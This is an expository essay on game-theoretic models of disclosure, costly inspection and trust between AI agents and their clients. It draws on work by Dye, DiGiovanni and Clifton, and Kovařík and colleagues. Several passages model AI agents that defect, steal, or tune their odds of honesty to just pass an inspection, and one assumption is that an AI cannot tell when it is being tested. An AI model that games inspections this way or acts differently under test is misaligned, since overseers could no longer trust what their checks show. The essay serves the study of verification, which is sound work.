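A reliable agent may be silent because it has no proof to offer. Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985. Suppose that half of all agents hold evidence of their reliability, and the client can't tell which half. Out of 100 agents, 50 have no evidence and average 0.5. Another 50t have evidence but hide it because their reliability is below t, and they average t/2. An agent at the threshold must get the same from silence as from disclosure, so the average over all the silent agents has to equal t:

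(50 × 0.5 + 50t × t/2) / (50 + 50t) = t

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Agents with evidence of a lower reliability stay silent, and others can't tell them apart from agents that have no evidence. As a result, an agent with a reliability of 0.9 and no way to prove it is also treated as if its reliability were 0.41.

The same calculation shows how the payment for silence changes as evidence becomes more common.

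| Share of agents with evidence | Payment for silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.09 |

When few agents can prove anything, a bad agent loses almost nothing by keeping quiet. Pressure to disclose becomes strong only once most agents can do so, so unravelling can't explain why the first agents would acquire the ability, and it may even discourage them. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) cites a 1985 paper by Matthews and Postlewaite in which sellers avoid testing their products so that buyers can't demand the results. It also cites work by Michael Grubb on sellers who withhold good news because disclosing it now would make later silence harder to explain.

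An agent can also be worse off because it can run tests in private and choose which results to show. If it passes a test half the time and runs it five times, it will have at least one pass to show 97 percent of the time. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender that publicly commits to one experiment and can then run others privately and select which results to disclose. If the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender could gain by selecting results after its best experiment, then in every equilibrium the sender gets less than it would if it could commit to running only the announced experiment. Such a sender would benefit from showing that it has run no other experiments, which would satisfy Milgrom's condition that the buyer can detect withholding.

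### What people infer from silence

Unravelling also depends on how sceptical the client is. Jin and colleagues tested this on 324 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired a sender with a receiver and drew a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender saw the number and could report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of one half. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. In theory, senders should report any number from 2 up, and receivers should take silence to mean 1.

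Senders reported about 95 percent of 4s and 5s and more than 80 percent of 3s, but only 44.5 percent of 2s and 11 percent of 1s. Receivers who got no feedback guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average when a sender stayed silent, so a sender with a 2 did better by not reporting it. Receivers knew that senders rarely reported 1s, but they underestimated how often senders reported 2s and 3s, so they guessed too high when a sender stayed silent.

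This leniency was hard to remove. Receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings when the researchers raised the stakes tenfold. Letting people alternate between the two roles made little difference, and neither did showing them, after the 45 rounds, how often senders had reported each number. Telling both players the true number after every round, in sessions where they also switched roles, did reduce the leniency. The average guess after a silence fell to 1.9, and in the last 15 rounds receivers hardly overestimated the number.

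A software client might do better than these people, either by working out the equilibrium or learning from thousands of deals. But it can learn from a deal only if it finds out what the silent agent was hiding. Jin and colleagues similarly distinguish cereal, whose crunch a buyer notices at once, from a restaurant kitchen, whose cleanliness a diner may never learn about. A client soon knows whether an agent delivered on time, but it may never discover that the agent copied the client's data. Silence is therefore likely to hurt an agent least where its faults are hardest to notice.

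### When both sides have something to show

Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara, Andrew Postlewaite and Kotaro Suzumura extended the analysis in 1990 to games in which several players can reveal private information to one another before they act. Unravelling can then happen on both sides at once. When two manufacturers each decide how much to produce, a firm with low costs wants its rival to know about them, because the rival will then produce less. Each firm therefore reads the other's silence as a sign of high costs. A low-cost firm gains from revealing its costs whatever its rival does, so neither has to wait for the other to disclose.

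In other games, neither side gains by revealing its information first. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the example of two firms that bid for a prize and must both pay their bids, whoever wins. Each firm's value for the prize lies between 0 and 1, and only that firm knows it. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value, and each bids half the square of its value. Firms with values of 0.8 and 0.6 would bid 0.32 and 0.18, so the winner would gain 0.48 and the loser would lose 0.18. If they could compare values and agree that only the firm with the higher one makes a token bid, the winner would gain nearly 0.8 and the loser would lose nothing.

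Both firms would prefer this, but the loser would do even better by overstating its value. The agreement therefore needs proof of both values, and each firm needs to know that its rival will keep to the agreement after seeing the proof.

### Proving one fact may reveal others

A restaurant can post its hygiene grade without publishing its recipes, but an agent that opens its code to prove that it keeps its promises may also reveal its price limit. Okuno-Fujiwara and his co-authors gave a similar example, in which a firm that stays silent to protect a secret technology also hides other useful information.

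*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the problem with two countries on the verge of war over some territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Only country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong. Suppose a weak army wins with probability 0.3 and a strong one with probability 0.7, the territory is worth 1, and war costs each side 0.1.

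A weak country 2 will accept a share as low as 0.2, which is what it expects from fighting, but a strong one will accept no less than 0.6. If country 1 thinks country 2 has less than a two-thirds chance of being strong, its best offer is 0.2. A strong country 2 then refuses and fights, which leaves it with 0.6 and country 1 with 0.2, and the war destroys the other 0.2 that they could have shared.

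A strong country 2 would like to prove its strength, but inspectors who came to assess its army would also find a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could attack whether or not there was a war. If that attack would take another 0.15 from country 2, opening up would get it a share of 0.6 but leave it with 0.45, so it stays silent and fights. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect AI agents to face similar problems if they have to share their source code, or all the parameters of a neural network whose parts don't separate cleanly.

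For an agent proving its reliability, the loss from such a leak works like the disclosure cost c. A loss of 0.3 for every agent would keep the lowest 60 percent silent. If the loss is instead a fixed share of the agent's reliability, the result depends on whether that share is more or less than half. If it is less, an agent at any threshold keeps more by disclosing than the average reliability of the silent agents below it, so unravelling is complete. If it is more, no one discloses, because even a perfect agent would keep less than the 0.5 it gets when everyone stays silent.

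Sometimes the other side would exploit the same information that makes an agent attractive. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where a fully informed audience would offer the sender the least the sender would accept. It finds that, in some equilibria, such a sender is worse off being able to disclose evidence than having none to disclose.

Disclosing only part of the information solves this problem in some cases but not all. If country 2 could show its strength and keep its weak point hidden, a strong country would do so, and silence would mean weakness. But DiGiovanni and Clifton also give an example in which partial disclosure isn't enough. A village lies along the left and bottom edges of a square mountain, and its warriors are camped somewhere on the slope. The further the warriors are from the nearer of these two edges, the stronger they are. The attackers want to land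 close to the warriors, while the villagers want the attackers to land far from the village.

If the villagers say nothing, the attackers infer that the warriors are close to an edge, but not which one. They aim for a point between the edges that is further from the village than any camp the villagers would keep secret. Silence is therefore better than the truth for weak warriors, and unravelling stops early. On a mountain one unit wide, the villagers reveal only camps more than about 0.38 from both edges and conceal the other 62 percent of positions. When they conceal the camp, the attackers demand the whole territory, the villagers refuse, and both sides suffer losses in the fight that follows.

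### Disclosing only to a player that has bound itself

Country 2's problem is that it must reveal everything before it knows what country 1 will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure, in which one side reveals information only if the other has committed to use it in an agreed way. Country 2 reveals its information if and only if country 1 has committed to offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning and not to exploit the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2.

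In the general model, any number of players hold private information, and each submits a commitment device. All of them submit at the same time, without seeing what the others have chosen. A device contains two rules:

- The disclosure rule looks at the other players' devices and decides, for each of those players, whether to reveal its owner's exact private information or nothing.
- The action rule picks its owner's move, using the other devices, whatever information they have disclosed, and a random signal that all players can see.

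Suppose the players are aiming for an outcome, such as the peaceful split. Each submits a device that discloses that player's information to every player with a matching device. If all the devices match, each carries out its player's part of the outcome. If one player submits something else, the other devices share information with one another, reveal nothing to that player, and make the moves that hurt that player most.

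DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this is an equilibrium whenever the target payoffs meet two conditions. Their result is a folk theorem, meaning that it describes all the payoffs that equilibria can support.

- The payoffs are feasible, meaning that some joint plan for the players, possibly using the random signal, would produce them.
- The payoffs are individually rational for players who know their own private information but not that of others. The other players must be able to punish each player so that, whatever private information it has, it could expect no more by holding out than the target gives it.

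The result holds because a player that submits a different device learns nothing about the others and faces the punishment, so by the second condition it can't expect to gain. Conversely, every equilibrium of the game meets both conditions.

The disclosure has to be conditional because of the second condition. If the punishing players revealed their information to the player they were punishing, that player could use it to limit the damage. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that an earlier scheme by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes, whose devices disclose unconditionally, supports fewer outcomes for this reason.

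The theorem also removes a constraint that usually prevents efficient bargains. A weak country 2 would like the 0.7 meant for a strong one, so an agreement that relied on its word would fail. With verified disclosure, it can't pass itself off as strong. Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for players who can commit but can't verify each other's information, and hers allows only agreements in which nobody gains by lying.

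But as with CliqueBot, the theorem shows only what is possible. The outcome in which a strong country 2 stays silent and fights also meets both conditions, so it is still an equilibrium. Country 1 may not prefer the new agreement. If it thinks weak and strong armies are equally likely, it expects 0.5 whether it commits or gambles on the low offer. If country 2's share of the agreement were 0.05 smaller, both countries would expect to gain, but they would first have to settle on that figure.

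### A program that discloses conditionally

Like CliqueBot, the devices in the theorem cooperate only with exact matches. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote εGroundedFairSIRBot (SIR stands for "strategic information revelation"), which judges other programs by what they do. It builds on Oesterheld's program, which simulates its opponent.

1. To choose a move, the program simulates the other programs' disclosure decisions. If any of them would refuse to disclose to it, it punishes.
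2. If all would disclose, it simulates their moves. It plays its part of the target if they would play theirs, and otherwise punishes.
3. To decide whether to disclose, it runs both kinds of simulation and discloses to everyone if all the others would disclose and play their parts. If someone wouldn't, it still discloses to players that disclose to it and join in the punishment, since they may need its information to punish effectively.
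4. With a small probability ε, it skips some of these checks and cooperates, so that the chain of simulations can end.

Private information makes the chain of simulations harder to stop than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each simulation can start several more and a program can't play its part of the target until it has the others' information. The programs therefore share a random number at each level of the chain, which makes them skip checks together. No program can detect which level it is on, since one that could might follow the target in simulations and deviate from it in the real game.

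The random skipping can let a player gain a little by switching to another program. The gain is at most ū × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1), where ū is the highest payoff any player can get in the game. This limit is about 2 percent of ū if ε is 1 percent, and about 23 percent if ε is 10 percent.

A small ε is safer but makes the chain of simulations far longer. The chain is sure to end only when the random numbers at two successive levels both fall below ε. On average, that takes about 110 levels if ε is 10 percent and about 10,000 if it is 1 percent. Since the number of simulations can grow exponentially with the number of levels, a practical version would probably have to store and reuse results. DiGiovanni and Clifton think neural networks could learn the parts of the program that choose moves, but leave open how to build the program with machine learning.

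### What conditional disclosure assumes

In the model, players can withhold information but never falsify it, and they can be sure that each player's device controls what that player does. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that an agent would need some way to demonstrate that the code it shares is the code that governs its behaviour. They add that no present-day AI system or human institution is as transparent and as capable of commitment as their framework requires.

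Sharing code creates a further problem because the other side may find private information in it before any disclosure rule has run. One remedy is to build agents in modules, so that an agent can share the code for its strategy without sharing the code that contains its private information. Another is for each agent to put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code, work out what the devices would do, and report only the resulting moves and permitted disclosures to the agents outside. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device would not disclose, the box deletes its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that cryptographic methods for computing on private data might make something like this possible.

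The agents also have to understand each other's devices. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that agents from different developers could recognise them unless the developers had coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that agents could end up with incompatible ways of committing.

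Even if all this worked, agents in the model can choose what private information to disclose but not whether others can read their devices. A player may submit a device that ignores the others, but they can see that it does. An agent outside the model could try to hide its device as well as its information. Others would then have no reason to disclose anything to it, so it would have to decide whether what it could learn from them was worth letting them read its rule for disclosing its own information.

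## How the cost of inspection changes honesty and trust

In the disclosure models, the agent pays to show something and the client reads it for free. But reading another agent's program takes work. Someone has to set up a copy, run it on realistic cases and interpret the results. A client who expects to find nothing wrong will be tempted to skip this work, and an agent that expects her to skip it will be tempted to cheat. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) work out where these two temptations balance.

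### The trust game with a paid inspection

The paper adds one option to the trust game between Alice and Bobble. Honest management still earns each side $25,000, theft costs Alice $100,000 and earns Bobble $150,000, and walking out earns neither anything. Bobble now shares part of the AI's source code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sealed-off test environment and learn whether it will cooperate. She trusts it if it will and walks out if it won't. The paper assumes that the AI can't tell when someone is testing it, or at least can't act on that knowledge.

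In the only stable outcome in which Alice ever trusts Bobble, both act partly at random. If Bobble were always honest, Alice could save 7 by trusting it without inspecting, but if she never inspected, Bobble would steal. A player acts at random only when its options are equally good, so each side's probabilities have to make the other side indifferent between its options.

Let d be the probability that Bobble's AI defects. If Alice trusts it without inspecting, she expects 25(1 − d) − 100d. If she inspects, she expects 25(1 − d) − 7, because she avoids every theft but pays the programmer. The two payoffs are equal when 100d = 7, so the AI defects 7 percent of the time.

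Let s be the probability that Alice inspects. An honest AI earns Bobble 25 whether she inspects or not. A dishonest one earns him 150 if she doesn't inspect and nothing if she does, for an average of 150(1 − s). The two averages are equal when 1 − s is 25/150, or one sixth. Alice therefore inspects five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble without inspecting.

Out of 1,000 such deals, about 930 are honest. Alice catches the AI preparing to steal in another 58, and about 12 thefts succeed. On average, Alice gains 16.25 and Bobble gains 25. Without inspection, both would gain nothing. If every deal were honest and nobody had to check, they would gain a total of 50, and the extra 8.75 would all go to Alice.

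### What an inspection is worth

Kovařík and colleagues define the value of information from an inspection as how much it would raise Alice's expected payoff. They take what she would expect to get if she could choose the best reply to each of the AI's possible moves, and subtract what she would expect to get if she had to choose one reply without knowing the move. The difference depends on how likely she thinks theft is.

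| Chance of theft | Alice's best result without inspecting | Her result if inspection were free | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 7% | 16.25 | 23.25 | 7 |
| 20% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 72% | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An inspection is worthless when Alice already knows what she'll find. Without an inspection, she would trust the AI if the chance of theft were below 20 percent, so inspecting helps her by preventing thefts. Above 20 percent she would walk out, so inspecting helps because it could reveal an honest AI.

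The paper proves that whenever a client inspects sometimes but not always, the value of information must equal the cost of inspecting. If the value were higher, she would always inspect, and if it were lower, she never would. At a cost of 7, two chances of theft in the table meet this condition, 7 percent and 72 percent, but only the first supports any trust. At 72 percent, Alice would walk out whenever she didn't inspect. Theft would then never succeed, so Bobble would do better by being honest, and the chance of theft would not stay at 72 percent.

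The table also shows that trust ends when an inspection costs more than 20. An inspection is never worth more than that to Alice, so above that price she never buys one and the original game returns. Her expected payoff gives the same limit. At a cost of c, the AI defects with probability c/100, which leaves Alice with 25 − 1.25c. This falls to zero when c is 20, because the chance of theft is then one in five and she no longer gains by trusting the AI.

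Below that limit, walking out is still an equilibrium. If Alice thinks the chance of theft is 72 percent or more, an inspection for 7 isn't worth buying, so she walks out. Bobble then gets nothing, no matter what its AI would have done, so it has no reason to make the AI more honest. Inspection, like the readable programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, makes a good equilibrium possible without removing the bad one.

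### Cheaper inspection brings more honesty

One might expect Alice to inspect more often when inspecting gets cheaper. In the equilibrium with trust, she doesn't.

| Cost of inspection | AI defects | Alice inspects | Alice gains | Bobble gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 83% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 83% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 83% | 6.25 | 25 |
| 19 | 19% | 83% | 1.25 | 25 |
| 21 | Alice walks out | never | 0 | 0 |

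Alice has to inspect at the rate that keeps Bobble indifferent between honesty and theft. Her costs don't affect Bobble's payoffs, so this rate is the same at any cost below 20. Bobble has to steal at the rate that keeps Alice indifferent between inspecting and trusting, so the rate of theft changes in proportion to her inspection cost. Kovařík and colleagues show that this pattern holds in any game of this kind. A finite number of thresholds divide the possible costs into ranges, and within a range, each equilibrium continues with the client's strategy unchanged while the agent's strategy changes linearly with the cost. A game with n moves on each side can have 2ⁿ or more thresholds.

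The important column for the question of incentives is Bobble's payoff, which jumps from 0 to 25 when the cost of inspection drops below 20 and doesn't change after that. If Bobble's AI is too expensive to inspect, Bobble has a strong reason to lower that cost, but only until Alice starts inspecting. Bobble doesn't gain from the extra thefts at a cost of 19, because Alice inspects often enough that theft earns no more than honesty.

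Alice, however, gains 1.25 for every 1 that the cost of inspection falls. She saves about 0.83 on programmers and gains the other 0.42 because the AI is honest more often. So once inspection is cheap enough to happen at all, the client has more reason than the agent to invest in better inspection tools.

Bobble may still have one reason to lower the cost further, because Alice might walk out without inspecting. At a cost of 7, she does this if she thinks theft is at least 72 percent likely. The threshold rises to 96 percent at a cost of 1 and to 99.6 percent at 0.1. An agent with a poor reputation might therefore want inspection to cost much less than 20, even though this wouldn't raise its payoff once Alice trusts it.

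The balance between the two sides also leads to odd predictions about rewards and punishments. If an outsider doubled Bobble's profit from an honest deal to 50, the AI would still defect 7 percent of the time, but Alice would inspect two times in three instead of five in six. If Alice paid Bobble 5 each time she inspected and found the AI honest, inspecting would cost her more, and the defection rate would rise to 11.4 percent. If Bobble had to pay Alice 40 each time she caught its AI defecting, she would gain more from inspecting, and the rate would fall to 5 percent.

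*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) describes the same prediction for inspection games, in which an authority pays to check whether someone has met a standard. In theory, fines deter violations, but bonuses for compliance encourage violations. In the experiment, fines did deter violations. An earlier version, *Inducing Good Behavior* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2010), contrasts the prediction about bonuses with own-payoff effects, in which people respond directly to a change in their own rewards. An agent that learned from its rewards instead of calculating an equilibrium might respond in the same way, so a bonus for honesty could encourage it to be honest.

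### Trust games in general

The Alice and Bobble example is one case of a theorem by Kovařík and colleagues about what they call generalised trust games. A game belongs to this class if letting the agent visibly commit to one move before the client chooses hers would leave both players strictly better off than in any equilibrium without commitment. The theorem also requires that, when the client has several equally good replies to one of the agent's moves, the agent does equally well whichever she picks.

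Under these conditions, if inspection is cheap enough, the game has an equilibrium in which the client sometimes inspects and both players do strictly better than in any equilibrium without inspection. The argument for the simplest case is as follows.

1. Take the move the agent would commit to if it could, and the client's best reply. In the example, these are honesty and trust.
2. Without inspection, this pair can't be an equilibrium, because it is better for both players than every equilibrium. The client is already making her best reply, so the agent must have a tempting alternative, such as theft.
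3. The client inspects just often enough to remove the temptation. For each alternative, divide the agent's gain if it goes unnoticed by its loss if the client discovers it. Theft gains Bobble 125 or loses it 25, which is a ratio of 5. The alternative with the highest ratio r sets the inspection rate, r/(1 + r), which is again five sixths.
4. The agent takes the tempting alternative at a rate proportional to the cost of inspection. As the cost approaches zero, both players' payoffs approach what they would get with a visible commitment.

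The theorem applies where a lack of trust in the agent is the only thing that prevents cooperation. In other games, inspection may help one player at the other's expense or even hurt both. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, for games in general, predicting whether inspection will help is a kind of problem that no known method can solve quickly when the games are large. But if the cost of inspection is low and the payoffs contain no coincidences, such as two outcomes worth exactly the same to a player, a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

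### How a small cost can undo a commitment

Economists who studied costly observation before anyone applied it to AI were more pessimistic. Morgan and Vardy (2013) show that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the first player's move leaves both players with the same payoffs as if the move were unobservable. Their examples include a game in which one firm decides how much to produce before its rival does.

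Suppose two firms have no production costs and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm goes first and the other sees its choice, the first produces 6 and the second 3, and they earn 18 and 9. The first firm gains from being seen because its rival then produces less. Now suppose the rival has to pay a cent to look. Whatever the chance that the rival is looking, exactly one level of output is best for the first firm, so the rival can work out what it is and save the cent. Since the rival isn't looking, the first firm has no reason to produce 6, and both firms produce 4 again.

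Bobble avoids this problem because its only options are honesty and theft, which are very different but can be equally good for it. Alice can't predict which she'll face, so she still has a reason to pay for an inspection. An agent that could be slightly dishonest would be more like the firm.

Morgan and Vardy also find that commitment regains its value when players are less than perfectly rational. In one such model, quantal-response equilibrium, players choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. An observer can't be sure what the other side has done without looking, so looking is worth something. Real agents make mistakes too, which suggests that a tiny cost of looking would reduce the value of commitment less among them than among the perfectly rational firms.

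### When inspection reveals only the odds

In the later paper by Kovařík and colleagues, robots act partly at random and can be slightly dishonest. Bob's robot offers Alice an investment. If she lends the robot 100 and it is honest, she and Bob split a profit of 40. If it steals the money, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Inspecting the robot costs her 2.

If the inspection revealed exactly what the robot would do, the earlier analysis would apply. The robot would steal 2 percent of the time, Alice would inspect 80 percent of the time, and they would gain 17.6 and 20. But suppose the robot decides by an unpredictable random draw. Inspection then reveals only h, the probability that the robot will be honest.

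Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that is always honest. He could instead send one that is honest 99 percent of the time, because Alice would still want to trust it if she inspected it. He can keep lowering the probability of honesty, h, as long as trusting the robot is better for Alice than walking out. This holds when 20h is more than 100(1 − h), which means h is above 100/120, or about 83.3 percent.

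Alice needs h to be at least 102/120, or 85 percent, to recover the 2 she spent on the inspection. But she has already spent that money when she decides whether to trust the robot, so it no longer affects her decision. Bob can therefore set h just above 83.3 percent. When Alice trusts such a robot, he earns about 33 and she earns almost nothing.

Alice can foresee that an inspection will at best reveal a robot barely worth trusting. She would lose nearly 2 by inspecting, so she does better by walking out straight away. No one inspects, and the only equilibrium is the original one, where both get 0. Inspection would have protected Alice from robots that are sure to steal, but it fails because Bob can take nearly all the benefit of any deal that passes inspection.

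The paper also shows that when inspection reveals only the odds, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, however little inspection costs. If Bob always sends the same robot, Alice already knows its odds in equilibrium and would learn nothing by paying to see them.

This argument depends on both papers' assumption that Alice always makes her best reply to what an inspection reveals. Suppose instead that she deals through software that rejects any robot with less than a 95 percent chance of being honest, and that Bob knows this. A robot that just passes earns Alice 14 and Bob 24. If an inspection costs 2, there is an equilibrium in which Bob sends such a robot 98 percent of the time and one that is certain to steal otherwise, while Alice inspects 76 percent of the time. On average she gains 11.7 and he gains 24, so both do much better than by making no deal.

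Alice would lose 12.8 at the moment she rejected a robot with a 94 percent chance of being honest, so Bob will doubt her threat to reject it unless he can see that her software forces her to. An agent that inspects others may therefore need to let them read at least the rule it uses to accept or reject them. Kovařík and colleagues list clients who carry out such threats as a topic for future work.

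### Trusting an agent only partly

Alice can also make inspection worthwhile without committing to anything if she has a safer way of dealing with the robot. Kovařík and colleagues suggest she could secretly register her business where taxes are higher but the banks are more secure. This halves the profit from honest dealing and cuts the amount the robot can steal by three quarters.

| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partly | Alice walks out |
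|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot is honest** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot steals** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

After an inspection, Alice now compares full trust with partial trust instead of with walking out. Full trust is at least as good for her when 20h − 100(1 − h) ≥ 10h − 25(1 − h). This simplifies to 85h ≥ 75, so h must be at least 88.2 percent. Bob will not choose a lower h, because if Alice moved to partial trust, his expected gain would drop from 29.4 to about 12. At 88.2 percent, Alice expects 5.9 from the robot before paying for the inspection. This is enough to cover the cost of inspecting, which her expected gain could not do when her only alternative was to walk out.

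In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the robot with h at 88.2 percent and sometimes sends one that is certain to steal. Alice sometimes inspects the robot, then trusts it fully if it is the first kind and walks out if it is the second. When she doesn't inspect, she partially trusts it.

Inspecting saves Alice 25 whenever Bob has sent the robot that is sure to steal. When inspection costs 2, Bob therefore sends that robot 2/25 of the time, or 8 percent. Alice inspects 9/29 of the time, or 31 percent, which makes the two robots equally profitable for Bob. The table compares the outcomes at this cost. Its theft column gives the chance that the robot Bob sends, whichever it is, would steal if Alice trusted it.

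| What inspection reveals | Is partial trust possible? | Alice inspects | Robot would steal | Alice gains | Bob gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's move | Yes or no | 80% | 2% | 17.6 | 20 |
| Only the odds | No | never | Alice walks out | 0 | 0 |
| Only the odds | Yes | 31% | 19% | 3.4 | 17.2 |

Partial trust recovers most of Bob's gain but only a fifth of Alice's, and it works over a smaller range of inspection costs. With these payoffs, Alice stops inspecting once the cost passes about 4.8, compared with about 16.7 when inspection reveals the robot's move. Bob also does better if his robot's exact move is predictable, so he would benefit from a way to give up unpredictable randomness before Alice decides whether to inspect. This would have to be irreversible, since he would still be tempted to swap in a robot that sometimes cheats.

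Kovařík and colleagues prove that partial trust helps in a broader class of games, under several conditions. The agent must have only two moves, honesty and theft. Each higher level of trust must increase what both sides gain from honesty, what the client loses from theft, and what the agent gains from theft. The agent must also profit enough from honest dealing under full trust, or it would settle for a lower level of trust and cheat more.

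Finally, some lower level of trust must give the client a better return on what she risks than full trust does. In the example, full trust earns her 20 for every 100 at risk, while partial trust earns 10 for every 25. If she lent half as much, she would earn 10 with 50 at risk, the same return as full trust. This wouldn't help, because she could already get the same average result by flipping a coin between full trust and walking out.

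The robot must also not know how far Alice trusts it. If it knew, Bob could send one that was honest just over 83.3 percent of the time under full trust and always stole under partial trust. Alice's safer option would then be worthless, and she would again have nothing to gain by inspecting. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when inspection reveals only the odds, it can't produce an equilibrium better for both sides in any game where the agent sees the client's move before it acts. This could be a serious limit in practice, since an AI agent often needs to know which accounts it can use and how much it may spend.

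Inspection can be worthwhile for another reason if the two sides also have to coordinate. In another of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob each pick one of two projects. If they pick the same one, they then decide whether to trust each other within it, and if they pick different ones, they get nothing. Either can opt out before picking for a payoff of 1. Once they are in the same project, Alice can secure 9 in the first or 10 in the second by walking out, and Bob would then lose 99.

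Bob can still lower his robot's honesty until trusting it is worth no more to Alice than walking out, but this leaves her with 9 or 10, enough to pay for an inspection. She can also learn something by inspecting, because Bob slightly prefers the first project and she prefers the second. If an inspection costs 0.9, then in one equilibrium Bob's robot picks the first project a tenth of the time and Alice nearly always inspects. They gain 9 and about 21.7. Without inspection, both would opt out and get 1.

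### Who would pay to make inspection cheaper

Both papers treat the cost of inspection as fixed. Kovařík and colleagues note, however, that an owner who needs the client's trust might simplify the agent or pay part of the client's costs.

In the game with Bobble, Bobble could gain by subsidizing inspections of its AI. Suppose an inspection costs 30, so Alice walks out and both get 0. If Bobble pays 12 towards each inspection, Alice's cost falls to 18, and in one equilibrium she inspects five times in six and gains 2.5. Bobble earns 25 from the deal and pays out 10 on average, so it keeps 15. It would gain from any subsidy below 30 per inspection. Since Alice can bear up to 20 herself, a subsidy could support inspections that cost almost 50.

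If Bobble paid slightly more than the full cost of inspection, Alice would make money on each inspection and would always inspect. Bobble would then always be honest, and walking out would no longer be an equilibrium. If an inspection costs 7, a payment of 7.1 would leave Bobble with 17.9. That is less than the 25 it gets if Alice trusts it without a subsidy, but more than the zero it gets if she walks out. The payment is therefore worthwhile if Bobble thinks she would otherwise walk out more than about 28 percent of the time.

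Kovařík and colleagues doubt that an owner could bring the cost of inspection down to zero or below in practice. Even if the owner makes inspection as simple as possible and pays the client to do it, the client will be tempted to inspect less thoroughly, to save effort or keep some of the money. The temptation is strongest when the subsidy appears to be working, because a client who expects to find an honest agent has little reason to look carefully.

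Careless inspection could destroy the trust that the subsidy was meant to create. Suppose an inspection detects a planned theft with probability p. Even if Alice always inspects and trusts any AI that passes, theft earns Bobble 150(1 − p) on average, and honesty earns it 25. Theft is more profitable if p is below five sixths, and then no amount of inspecting will keep Bobble honest unless it faces some penalty beyond losing the deal. If inspections cost 7 and detect 90 percent of planned thefts, the equilibrium with trust survives, but Alice has to inspect 93 percent of the time instead of 83.

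Instead of paying a client to inspect an agent, which she might do carelessly, the owner can spend the money on making the agent easier to inspect, for example by giving it a simpler design or better documentation. The client can't keep that money for herself, and the same improvements can serve many clients. A client could still be careless, but a thorough inspection would cost her less.

If Alice's only alternative is to walk out, then once she is willing to inspect Bobble's AI, Bobble has little reason to spend more on making inspection cheaper. But if she could choose between several otherwise equally good agents, she would prefer the one that was cheapest to inspect. She would gain 22.5 from a deal if inspection cost 2, compared with 16.25 if it cost 7, so Bobble could lose her to a rival even though she was willing to inspect Bobble's AI.

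## Whether competition favours agents that can be read

If clients prefer agents that are easy to inspect, agents may become more readable even if none of them decides to. Firms copy the designs that earn the most and drop the rest, so a readable design spreads if it earns more than its rivals. Evolutionary game theory models this kind of process by giving each agent a fixed type, such as honest or dishonest, and letting types with higher payoffs become more common.

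### Recognising a cooperator

In 1986, the philosopher David Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always makes the move with the highest payoff for itself, so it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with partners it believes to be like itself and defects against the rest. Gauthier compared their expected payoffs to work out which disposition a rational agent would choose, but the same comparison also shows which type would spread.

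The result depends on how well others can tell an agent's disposition. Gauthier called agents transparent if others know their disposition for certain, opaque if others can't tell it at all, and translucent if others can judge it better than chance but sometimes get it wrong.

Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes two arguments that Gauthier weighs about transparent agents. The first favours straightforward maximisers because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Gauthier rejects it because the partner's move depends on the disposition it sees in the agent. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two constrained maximisers get 3 each, while a straightforward maximiser gets 1 with any partner.

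Translucent agents make mistakes, so the calculation needs three numbers. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate; if they don't, both defect. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind and cooperates with it. The average payoffs are then:

- Constrained maximiser: 1 + 2pr − q(1 − r)
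- Straightforward maximiser: 1 + 4qr

The constrained maximiser does better if p/q is greater than 2 + (1 − r)/2r. The 2 is the gain from exploiting a cooperator (4) divided by the gain from mutual cooperation (2). The other term accounts for the damage from being exploited, and it grows as cooperators become rarer.

| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must be greater than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 51.5 |
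| 10% | 6.5 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.06 |

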